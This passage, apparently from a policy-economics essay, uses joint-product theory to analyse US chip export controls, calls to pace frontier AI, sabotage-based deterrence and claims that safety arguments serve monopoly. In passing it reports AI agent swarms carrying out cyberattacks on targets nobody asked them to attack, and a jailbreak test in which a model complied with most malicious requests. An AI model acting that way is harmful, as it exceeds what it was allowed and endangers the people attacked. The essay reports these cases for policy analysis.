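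Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned this into a plan in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called on the industry to slow, but not halt, the improvement of its models. He was persuaded because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and because a swarm of agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps: companies let outside evaluators work inside them; companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress; and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. He writes that such a slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

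The claim that a slowdown costs nothing is partly commercial. If all the American companies slow down together, none of them loses customers to another. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, call this the companies' "enlightened self-interest", but Leicht adds that if a single major developer refused, almost as much risk would remain as before. The government would therefore have to write the agreement into law.

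The other half depends on China. Amodei wants any slowdown to be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, a passage that Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If the companies slow down by more than that, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. He thinks those projects would risk losing control of AI, which American companies are taking care to prevent, and that if the Chinese projects kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily. So he worries about both dangers in the table's first two rows.

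The size of the American lead thus limits how much caution is possible, and Amodei's essay proposes ways to widen it. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He also wants curbs on unauthorised distillation, which is training a model to imitate another developer's model without permission. He believes that these measures, if carried out well, will widen the United States' lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes this prediction in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), whose title states the newspaper's view of his motives. Amodei accepts that pacing AI worldwide will require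 China's cooperation.

Amodei's follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), kept this combination. Its third step is to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the essay also backs three bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Others have made similar pairings. In August the think tank IFP combined proposals for keeping America ahead with a recommendation that Washington and Beijing jointly prepare guidelines and verification measures for managing rapid AI progress.

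In joint-product terms, the chip controls are the activity, the lead is the private output, and time for safety work is the public one. The lamp lights the pavement and the keyhole at the same moment, but the controls' two outputs trade off against each other, because American companies lose a month of lead for every month of it they spend on caution.

The promise that American companies can be more cautious without losing any of their lead over Chinese ones holds only if tighter controls widen the lead at least as fast as the caution uses it up. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic estimated in May that tighter controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Using all of that lead to slow down would provide the extra year or two, but would leave American companies level with Chinese ones. If the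 lead were six months now and the controls stretched it to eighteen, American companies could slow down by twelve months and still have the six they started with.

It also follows that if the most dangerous project is an American one, delaying the Chinese laboratories behind it produces a public benefit only if the Americans use the time to be careful, and whether they would is disputed. The exception is a Chinese project that would be more dangerous than the American one at the same level of ability. Anthropic offers some evidence for this possibility. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. A US government testing centre also found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when attacked with a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That finding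 concerns misuse by customers, and is weaker evidence about whether a future Chinese system would escape its makers' control.

### What the lead is worth

Anthropic openly describes the private gains in its two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, American models are a year or two ahead, and Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. Democracies set the rules and norms for AI. America's advantage deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing in talks on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. In the worse scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese data centres have spread across much of the world, which gives Beijing influence over those markets.

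Anthropic would share in the American gains. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Under joint-product theory this is not an objection, because private gain keeps a provider supplying the public good. Some Chinese commentators draw a more critical conclusion from Anthropic's commercial interests.

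A lead may be worth less than either side assumes. Bauschard asks what the lead would be in, since the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI running in more factories and vehicles. The best model in September may also be second best in October. He argues that a lead counts when it makes a material difference to what one side can do to the other. A few months' lead on a leaderboard may have very little military value, so an enforcer that values enforcement for its military edge should ask what the extra months would let its forces do.

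Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that humans may lose control of AI, but in the passages on China he assumes that whichever government owns the technology will control it. This matters for the joint-product model too, because a lead in AI is not a private gain if the leader cannot control its systems. The enforcer has to believe that a rival's AI is dangerous enough to stop, but that it can manage its own well enough to benefit from it. These beliefs are compatible if the enforcer's developers really are more careful, but the case for a private gain weakens the more the danger is present whoever develops the AI.

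### American chip controls

American export controls on AI chips are the closest existing thing to enforcement against another country's AI. They began with chipmaking machines. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes and which China's factories need to produce the most advanced chips at scale. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the chips themselves and a much wider range of equipment.

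These controls applied to sales, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in another country. BIS (2026), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, announced a rule against this in November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement, though the exporter has to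 report the transactions.

The official purpose of the export controls, and the usual arguments for them, have little to do with loss of control over AI. BIS said the new rule is meant to protect national security while promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate in June, stressed that export controls are important to "preserving America's technological, economic, and national-security advantages". The table classes these benefits as private. If the controls also lower the risk of catastrophe, they do so largely as a by-product.

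The restrictions appear to have a large effect on the chips available to Chinese laboratories. Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that the best American-designed AI chips were around four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies' output was probably about a hundred times greater. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate in the same paper is that the United States will have roughly eleven times as much AI computing power as China if Washington tightens the restrictions.

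The effect on models looks much smaller. Anthropic said America led by "at least several months" in May, a small lead for a country with such an advantage in chips. Chips may matter less than supporters of the controls think, but Anthropic favours the explanation that the controls are being evaded. Federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. DeepSeek reportedly trained its latest model on chips that American companies may not sell there, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained theirs in South-East Asian data centres, a practice the November rule is meant to end. Chinese laboratories have also opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

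Executives at leading Chinese laboratories lend some support to Anthropic's explanation. They say that a shortage of computing power is a main constraint and that the controls cause it. One of them, at a large cloud company, described the effect of getting American chips as "huge, really huge", but he had a reason to stress the benefit because he was arguing that China should not worry about importing them. However, Global Times cites Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, for the view that China could catch up with American model makers as soon as this year.

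None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the controls. Chhabra asked the senators where the competition would stand without them, which is the right question, but he had no comparison with which to answer it. The figures support the claim that the controls have made computing power scarce in China. The controls have plausibly also delayed Chinese models by some months. The figure of 12 to 24 months is a forecast that depends on Washington closing the leaks, and the November rule is too recent to show whether it can close any of them.

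The leaks also matter for the theory because they make the lead less excludable. Anthropic complains that distillation lets Chinese laboratories "free-ride" on American research, which is an apt term. If a rival can copy a new model within months, others get part of what its developer paid for, and a government has less private reason to enforce anything. Measures against smuggling and distillation therefore slow the rival and also raise the excludable share of the benefits from slowing it.

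### Sabotage without a lead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely much less on a lead as the motive for stopping a project. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence modelled on the nuclear stand-off. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks on its model training and going as far as strikes on its data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying. They think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already approaching this situation, and they recommend steps to keep it stable, such as making data centres more transparent, building them far from cities and telling rivals in advance how a conflict would escalate.

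The saboteur's motive here is survival. In the terms of the earlier example, it has a very large $a_i$ and needs no private gain. Such a state might act alone, but when several states are threatened, the survival motive does not determine which of them acts. If China and Russia both feared an American project, each would prefer that the other attacked the data centre and suffered the retaliation.

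A private gain could decide whether a state enforces, since a state that is catching up moves closer to the lead when it cripples the leader's project. The enforcer therefore need not be the leading state. China has laboratories that could take the lead, so it would gain more than Russia from a halt to American AI and would have a stronger reason to enforce one.

Their strategy has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation (keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states), and competitiveness, which includes making AI chips at home. In the joint-product model, a private gain can give a country a reason to enforce deterrence only if the gain comes from the enforcement itself. Gains from competitiveness do not. A chip factory in Arizona strengthens the United States whether or not the country ever sabotages a rival project, so the factory gives it no additional reason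 to do so.

Export controls fit the model better, because keeping chips from a rival both slows the rival and protects the owner's lead. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made that connection when it turned the strategy into advice for the US government. It recommended stronger export controls and technology to verify where chips are, and presented the whole package as a way to protect "U.S. leadership and global stability".

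### The example with a private gain

The earlier three-state example can show how much difference a private gain makes. Its figures are invented, and applying the joint-product model to AI enforcement is a derivation. State $i$ values the safety from $Q$ units of enforcement at $a_i \ln Q$, with $a_1 = 6$ and $a_2 = a_3 = 3$, and each unit costs 1. Without a private gain, State 1 supplied 6 units and the other two supplied none.

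Now let each unit that State 1 supplies also bring it a private gain of $g$, from a larger market share, say, or a military edge. The next unit is worth $6/Q + g$ to State 1, which keeps buying until this equals the cost of 1. In general,

$$\frac{a}{Q} + g = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = \frac{a}{1-g}.$$

With $g = 0.5$, State 1 supplies 6/0.5 = 12 units, twice as many as before. Its net benefit rises from 4.75 to 8.91. States 2 and 3 still supply nothing, and their net benefits rise from 5.38 to 7.45 each.

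In the original example, the three states together would also have chosen twelve units, and State 1 would also have got 8.91 by paying half the cost and leaving the rest to the others. Here State 1 pays the full cost of every unit, but its private gain in market share and military advantage returns half of that, so it acts as if the others were paying half. This is the best argument for letting an enforcer profit, because nobody has to negotiate a treaty or collect money from 190 governments.

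States 2 and 3 have no more reason to help than before. At $Q = 12$, the next unit of safety is worth only 3/12 = 0.25 to either of them and costs 1. Either would start buying only if its own private gain exceeded 0.75 per unit. And the more State 1 gains, the more the others would need to gain before they joined in:

| State 1's private gain per unit | Units State 1 supplies | Private gain at which State 2 or 3 would start buying |
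|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Above 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 8 | Above 0.625 |
| 0.50 | 12 | Above 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 24 | Above 0.875 |

The constant $g$ makes the example simpler and starker than reality. A state that passed the threshold in the last column would want more enforcement than State 1 does, so it would end up supplying all of it and State 1 would stop. If the private gain from each further unit shrank, as it probably would, both states could supply some of the enforcement. The example also counts State 1's gain but leaves out the target's loss.

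Private costs have the opposite effect. If lost chip sales raise the cost of a unit from 1 to 1.3, State 1 supplies 6/(1.3 − 0.5) = 7.5 units instead of 12. A moderate loss of sales removes three quarters of the increase that the private gain produced, which helps explain why chip companies and AI companies fight so hard over the rules.

A private gain can also lead a government to enforce when it doubts the warnings. This matters for the pessimists' strongest case, a government that thinks the warnings are science fiction and so has a small $a_i$. Such a government, with $a_1 = 1$ and $g = 0.9$, supplies 10 units, more than a worried government with $a_1 = 6$ and nothing to gain. If $g$ reaches 1, the private gain covers the whole cost, and the government will enforce even if it sees no danger.

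American policy in the autumn of 2026 looks a lot like this. Within days of Amodei's September essay, President Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. Two months later, his administration issued the rule on remote access. The administration rejected a slowdown that would have applied to American companies, but it didn't need to be convinced of any catastrophe to adopt a rule that slows Chinese ones.

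This is partly encouraging for anyone who wants enforcement for the sake of safety, because the controls exist and might not if they had depended on fear of superintelligence. But a government that acts for the private gain will enforce only as much as serves that gain. It will relax the controls on a dangerous project if selling chips to it becomes more profitable than withholding them, and it has no reason to stop a dangerous project of its own.

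### What bystanders do

Some other countries bear part of the cost of American enforcement, although not quite as the model's volunteers would. The Netherlands gave up sales of ASML's best machines to China, even though it has no leading AI company that would profit from a weaker Chinese competitor. It acted after American lobbying, so any private benefit probably came from the United States rather than from the enforcement itself, as with the selective incentives that Pedersen and colleagues describe.

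Malaysia and the four other countries in the November rule had less of a choice. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre now has to wait for its supplier to get an American licence, while an American-owned competitor nearby may qualify for the exemption. The difference has a security reason, since Washington can more easily hold an American company to account for where its chips go. Still, the Malaysian company bears part of the burden of enforcement, while its competitor gains commercially.

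European governments have not volunteered to help. When the call for a slowdown came in September, they replied that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao. They may have doubted the danger. But even a European government that took it seriously would gain little by adding its own controls, because it would share in any safety that American enforcement brings, and a longer American lead would do little for European companies. If the United States stood to gain more from enforcement, it would do more, and each further European contribution would be worth less.

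## The case that such restraint is a bid for monopoly

Most of the private gains that motivate enforcement are losses for someone else. An American military edge, for instance, is an edge over China. Many Chinese officials and scholars have concluded that safety is an excuse for pursuing these gains. Some Americans say much the same about the companies that call for a slowdown.

### Beijing's objections

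In July 2026 the United States and China were arguing about the copying of AI models. The Beijing company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which drew attention for its coding ability, and a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot attributed the model's performance to its own changes to the architecture. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) translates the phrase as "AI hegemony". The ministry argued that Chinese models had come out at about the same time as the leading American ones, that American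 companies distil Chinese models too, and that innovation is no country's exclusive privilege.

The ministry went further on 9 September, after American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. A spokesperson said Washington wanted to "maintain the U.S. monopoly in computing power and data" and to keep other countries from sharing in the benefits of AI, as Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. In the same statement, the spokesperson offered talks on AI.

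Neither exchange had much to do with catastrophe. Bessent complained in July that "open source is not open season on American IP" (intellectual property), and the ministry responded with a commercial accusation of its own. So when Amodei published his safety argument on 12 September, along with a call for tighter chip controls, Beijing had already spent the summer hearing that Chinese AI companies threatened American business.

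Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. A Global Times editorial more bluntly called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that would use "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to hold China back and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes these passages and President Trump, who responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins". Trump rejected Amodei's plan in order to keep that lead, which is the motive Global Times had attributed to Amodei for proposing it.

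The editorial also argues that shutting China out of global AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI. If so, enforcement would damage safety, the public good that is supposed to justify it.

These statements are weak evidence about anyone's motives. A government whose companies face sanctions would make these accusations whether or not they were true, and an enforcer would claim to be acting for safety either way.

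### What cooperation has meant so far

Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis, raised a difficulty that does not depend on motives. She told Castillo and Chan that the United States and China each want to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over them. If the United States wants China's help with the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting China's access to the most advanced chips, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

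Trump and Xi Jinping gave a partial answer when they met in Washington on 24 September. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.) Both governments confirmed the channel, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

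Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview after the summit in which he announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

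So the two governments can cooperate while one restricts the other's chips, but only on measures that do little to reduce either side's capabilities. A hotline and shared testing methods may prevent some accidents and misunderstandings. Persuading China to slow down would be much harder, because it would have to accept a limit proposed by a government that is trying to widen the gap between them.

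Even the offer to talk attracted suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators described it as a sign that Washington feared it was losing the race. But after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

### How Chinese scholars and engineers read the safety argument

Chinese scholars have focused on who profits. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, told Global Times that cheap Chinese open models, which anyone can download, were challenging Anthropic's business, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company that persuades people that AI will decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology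 company, which raises its valuation and the barriers to entering its industry. Liu still thinks people should take the long-term risks seriously.

The most detailed version of this argument is about an earlier Anthropic proposal. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, provided that laboratories in several countries did so together and could verify one another's compliance. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had confidentially filed to go public three days earlier, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. Much of the evidence of danger was also evidence of a good product. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own systems. A pause would also make it harder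 for new companies to enter the market.

The Fudan scholars' argument is weaker when Anthropic loses money. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The president told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Anthropic said a related Pentagon restriction would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The scholars present this episode, too, as part of the company's "safety narrative". But if profits and losses both count as proof of a commercial motive, nothing the company does could count as evidence against one.

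Some Chinese engineers have a different worry. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely shared blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who fears that a few companies will keep the best AI and leave everyone else with feeble versions. He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compares this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison Zhang condemns. Liu wants developers to supply the most advanced AI to everybody, openly and cheaply. In joint-product terms, he objects to the excludable share itself. He fears domination by the winner, the same danger Amodei sees in a Chinese lead.

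Zhang thinks Chinese readers underestimate how sincere the Americans are. At a conference in Seoul, she explained to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei wants democracies to have powerful AI first because he believes in democracy. The man found this too simple to be the whole story. She writes that analysts in Beijing look for signs of a coordinated plan in balance sheets and opinion polls, and so miss both the conviction and the infighting.

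There is certainly infighting. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to suppress cheaper open models, and Xiao makes a similar claim. But even if Anthropic were sincere, some objections would remain. *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026), a May commentary on Anthropic's plan for a lead of 12 to 24 months, argued that suppressing competitors abroad is contemptible "whatever its motives may be".

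### Sabotage and self-defence

The same disagreement exists among American strategists. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, criticised Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the plan for deterrence by sabotage, calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this criticism "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the unilateral and coercive act is the pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence, and a state that threatens to sabotage the attempt is trying to preserve a balance of power.

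The reply works well for a state that is behind and would be at most level with its rival after the sabotage. It works less well for a leader that cripples the runner-up. Such a leader may be defending itself, but it also moves closer to the dominance that Hendrycks and Khoja regard as aggression.

Their argument about trust also applies to the saboteur. They write that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. If so, a state whose project has just been sabotaged has no more reason to believe that the attacker will use its own AI peacefully.

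Hendrycks and Khoja do offer a standard that could apply to everyone. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and each generation builds the next. They define it by what a project does, regardless of who runs it. But they observe that most of the leading AI companies plan to attempt one. An American government that sabotaged a Chinese recursion while its own companies ran another would be enforcing a monopoly by this standard, even if it sincerely feared the Chinese one.

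Secrecy makes motives harder to judge. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can deter even if nobody finds out who did it. That may be true, but a target that does not know who attacked it is likely to suspect whoever gained.

### Why a good cause can suit a seller

Economists have studied similar suspicions about companies. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. The traditional way to hurt a competitor is to cut prices below cost, which means losing money now in the hope of charging more later. Raising a rival's costs can pay at once, even if the rival stays in business. The rival sells less or charges more, so the first firm can raise its own price or take some of the customers.

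The method can pay even if it raises the firm's own costs. Suppose a firm makes a product for 6 and sells it for 10. A new regulation raises its cost to 7 but hurts its competitors so much that the market price rises to 12. The firm's profit per sale rises from 4 to 5, so it will support the regulation, and it can truthfully say that it is accepting a burden for the public's sake.

AI policy offers several opportunities of this kind. Chip controls raise the cost of computing power for Chinese laboratories, while American ones can still buy chips freely. A safety rule can have a similar effect within a country. If every developer had to pay $20 million for outside testing, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it. A limit on the pace of progress might lock in companies' current ranking. The Fudan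 scholars cite an industry analyst, Holger Mueller, who asked whether Anthropic wanted a pause to protect its position or to gain time for its own development.

Salop and Scheffman's theory requires only one self-interested firm. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for American regulators, described how such a firm finds allies. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is named after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups didn't need to meet. Politicians could please both by repeating the Baptists' moral argument, without mentioning the bootleggers.

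In AI, the Baptists are the people who fear a catastrophe or a dictatorship, and the bootleggers are the companies and agencies that would gain from a weaker China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the defence contractor Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, while winning contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. The contracts don't prove that their warnings were false or insincere. Unlike Yandle's two groups, an AI company can be both Baptist and bootlegger, because its researchers may fear extinction while its shareholders stand to gain from a weaker rival.

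Neither the bootleggers' profits nor the Baptists' sincerity is evidence about whether Sunday drinking is harmful. A coalition's interests are more likely to show in the details of a rule. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler studied a well-known case in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). In the 1970s, American environmentalists and eastern coal producers both supported requiring new power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. The rule applied even to stations that burned western coal, which contains little sulphur. A simple limit on emissions would have let many stations comply by burning western coal, but it would not have helped the eastern mines.

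### Three motives behind the same conduct

A government that listens to both Baptists and bootleggers comes to care about both safety and the private gain. The earlier three-state example can show why outsiders struggle to tell how much it cares about each. As before, the figures are invented and the application to AI is a derivation.

An enforcer that values safety at $a \ln Q$ and gets a private gain of $g$ from each unit of enforcement supplies $Q = a/(1-g)$ units. Suppose observers see 12 units. Rearranging the formula gives

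$$a = 12(1-g),$$

which is one equation with two unknowns. Every private gain from 0 up to just under 1 fits the observation, each with a different level of concern for safety. The next table compares three enforcers that all supply 12 units.

| Concern for safety, $a$ | Private gain per unit, $g$ | Units supplied | Units if the danger halves | Units if the private gain halves | Units against an equally dangerous project that brings no private gain |
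|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12 | 6 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 12 | 6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The enforcer in the top row gets half the value of its last unit from safety, while the one in the bottom row gets a tenth from safety and the rest from market share and military advantage. A target that saw only their conduct could not tell the two enforcers apart.

Watching how the three states respond to danger doesn't show which of them are acting for profit. If new evidence halves the danger, and with it each state's $a$, all three cut their enforcement in half. The bottom enforcer cares little about safety, but its private gain covers nine tenths of the cost, so a small change in the value of safety can still change its enforcement a lot. The responses are exactly equal only because the example uses a logarithm, but in general an enforcer that does more when a project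 becomes more dangerous may still be acting mainly for profit.

Changes in the private gain are more informative. When the gain halves, the top enforcer still supplies 8 units and the bottom one supplies only about 2. The last column is even more informative, because each state supplies exactly $a$ units without a private gain.

### When a private gain buys too much enforcement

Hidden motives would matter less if every enforcer stopped at the best amount. In the earlier example, the best amount for the three states together was 12 units, which State 1 supplied when its private gain was 0.5. If the gain is larger, State 1 supplies more, and whether the extra is good depends on where the gain comes from.

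Suppose the private gain is positional, so that another state loses exactly what the enforcer gains. Each unit of enforcement then gives $g$ to State 1 and takes $g$ from the target. These cancel, so the best amount still satisfies 12/$Q$ = 1 and stays at 12. But State 1 ignores the target's loss, so with $a = 6$ and $g = 0.75$ it supplies 6/0.25 = 24 units, twice the best amount.

| State 1's private gain per unit | Units supplied | Net benefit, State 1 | Net benefit, States 2 and 3 (each) | Target's positional loss | Total |
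|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4.75 | 5.38 | 0 | 15.50 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8.91 | 7.45 | −6 | 17.82 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 13.07 | 9.53 | −18 | 14.14 |

The total in the last row is lower than in the first. Free-riding left the world with half the enforcement it should have had, but doubling the right amount is worse. The private gain stops being an improvement on free-riding once $g$ passes about 0.72. (The totals still leave out the target's own gain in safety, and any harm to it beyond the positional loss.)

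States 2 and 3 have no reason to object in this table, because they get the extra safety and the target bears the whole positional loss. But in practice, a state that gains power over its main rival may also gain power over everyone else. If the target and the two bystanders shared the positional loss equally, each bystander would get about 5.45 when $g$ = 0.5, slightly more than the 5.38 it gets without a private gain. At $g$ = 0.75, it would get only 3.53. So a bystander might welcome a moderately self-interested enforcer but oppose a very self-interested one.

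If State 1's private gain came at nobody else's expense, the conclusion from the last row would be reversed. With $g = 0.75$, the best amount would satisfy 12/$Q$ + 0.75 = 1, which gives 48 units, so State 1's 24 would be too few. But military advantage is almost entirely positional. Market share is mostly positional too, and customers can also lose when competition weakens. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, according to China Daily. If State 1 gained 0.75 from each unit of enforcement and everyone else together lost 1, the best amount would fall to 9.6 units.

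In practice, excess enforcement would probably mean controls on AI that endangers nobody. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policy has already gone this far, citing Washington's April 2025 ban on selling China Nvidia's H20, a chip for running trained models. Such a ban slows ordinary uses of AI, in medicine for example, as well as dangerous ones. However, developers also need chips to run large numbers of AI agents, including agents that do AI research, so the H20 is a less clear case than the essay suggests.

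### Signs that would separate the motives

A government's choice of targets is relevant to whether it is seeking a monopoly. According to the Cairo Review essay, early supporters of controlling computing power worried about misuse of advanced AI by anyone, but by October 2022 the focus had moved to China in particular. The November 2026 rule on remote access still depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a careful Chinese laboratory faces the same restriction as a reckless one, and neither can escape it by becoming safer. One would expect this from an enforcer that wants to protect a lead, but also from a worried government that can't tell careful Chinese laboratories from reckless ones because it has no way to inspect them.

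How Washington treats AI projects in friendly states would be better evidence of its motives, because stopping them brings little private gain. If it acted as firmly against an equally dangerous project in an allied country, greed would be an unlikely explanation. But American and Chinese companies are far ahead of the rest, so there has hardly been a case to examine.

The nearest substitute is how the United States treats its own companies. Trump rejected a slowdown in September and gave the American lead as his reason, which counts heavily against a safety motive. A partial exception came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic temporarily withdrew both models from everyone, so the order did harm an American company. But it restricted foreigners' access and did not bar Anthropic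 from developing the models or Americans from using them. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, compare the order to Cold War tactics.

A third sign is whether controls follow danger or market share. As the table of three enforcers suggests, we can't tell just from seeing controls tighten as one rival's models become more dangerous. It would be better to compare a harmless Chinese product that wins many customers with a dangerous one that wins few. If Washington acted against the first and ignored the second, its motive would be fairly clearly commercial. Kimi K3 can't settle the question, because a model that is better at coding is a stronger competitor and may also be better at cyberattacks.

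What officials and executives say when they are not arguing for safety can also help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in May 2025 that people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities and that the company was not a threat. He added that with unlimited computing power it might become "a closer competitor", and did not use the word "danger". Bessent's complaint about Kimi K3 concerned American property, but in November he cited the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks to justify the American lead.

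All three signs are more reliable when the fear is loss of control than when it is domination. An AI that escapes its makers' control is as dangerous in Texas as in Hangzhou, so a government that feared only this would treat projects the same way whatever their country. A government that fears domination has an honest reason to spare its friends and restrict its rival, so it will act much like a government seeking a monopoly. Beijing may not see much difference between the two, because the United States tries to prevent Chinese domination by staying ahead of China.

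## What alliance spending shows about private benefits and free-riding

Defenders and critics of self-interested enforcement agree that a private gain makes a state do more. Nobody has the data to test this for AI, but economists have spent sixty years testing it on NATO's military budgets. The tests are indirect because governments don't publish how much of their defence spending is meant to benefit their allies. The best opportunity came in 1967, when NATO's doctrine of flexible response made each ally more dependent on its own troops, so that more of the benefit from its defence spending was private. If private benefits reduce free-riding, the smaller allies should then have begun carrying more of the burden.

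### Before and after flexible response

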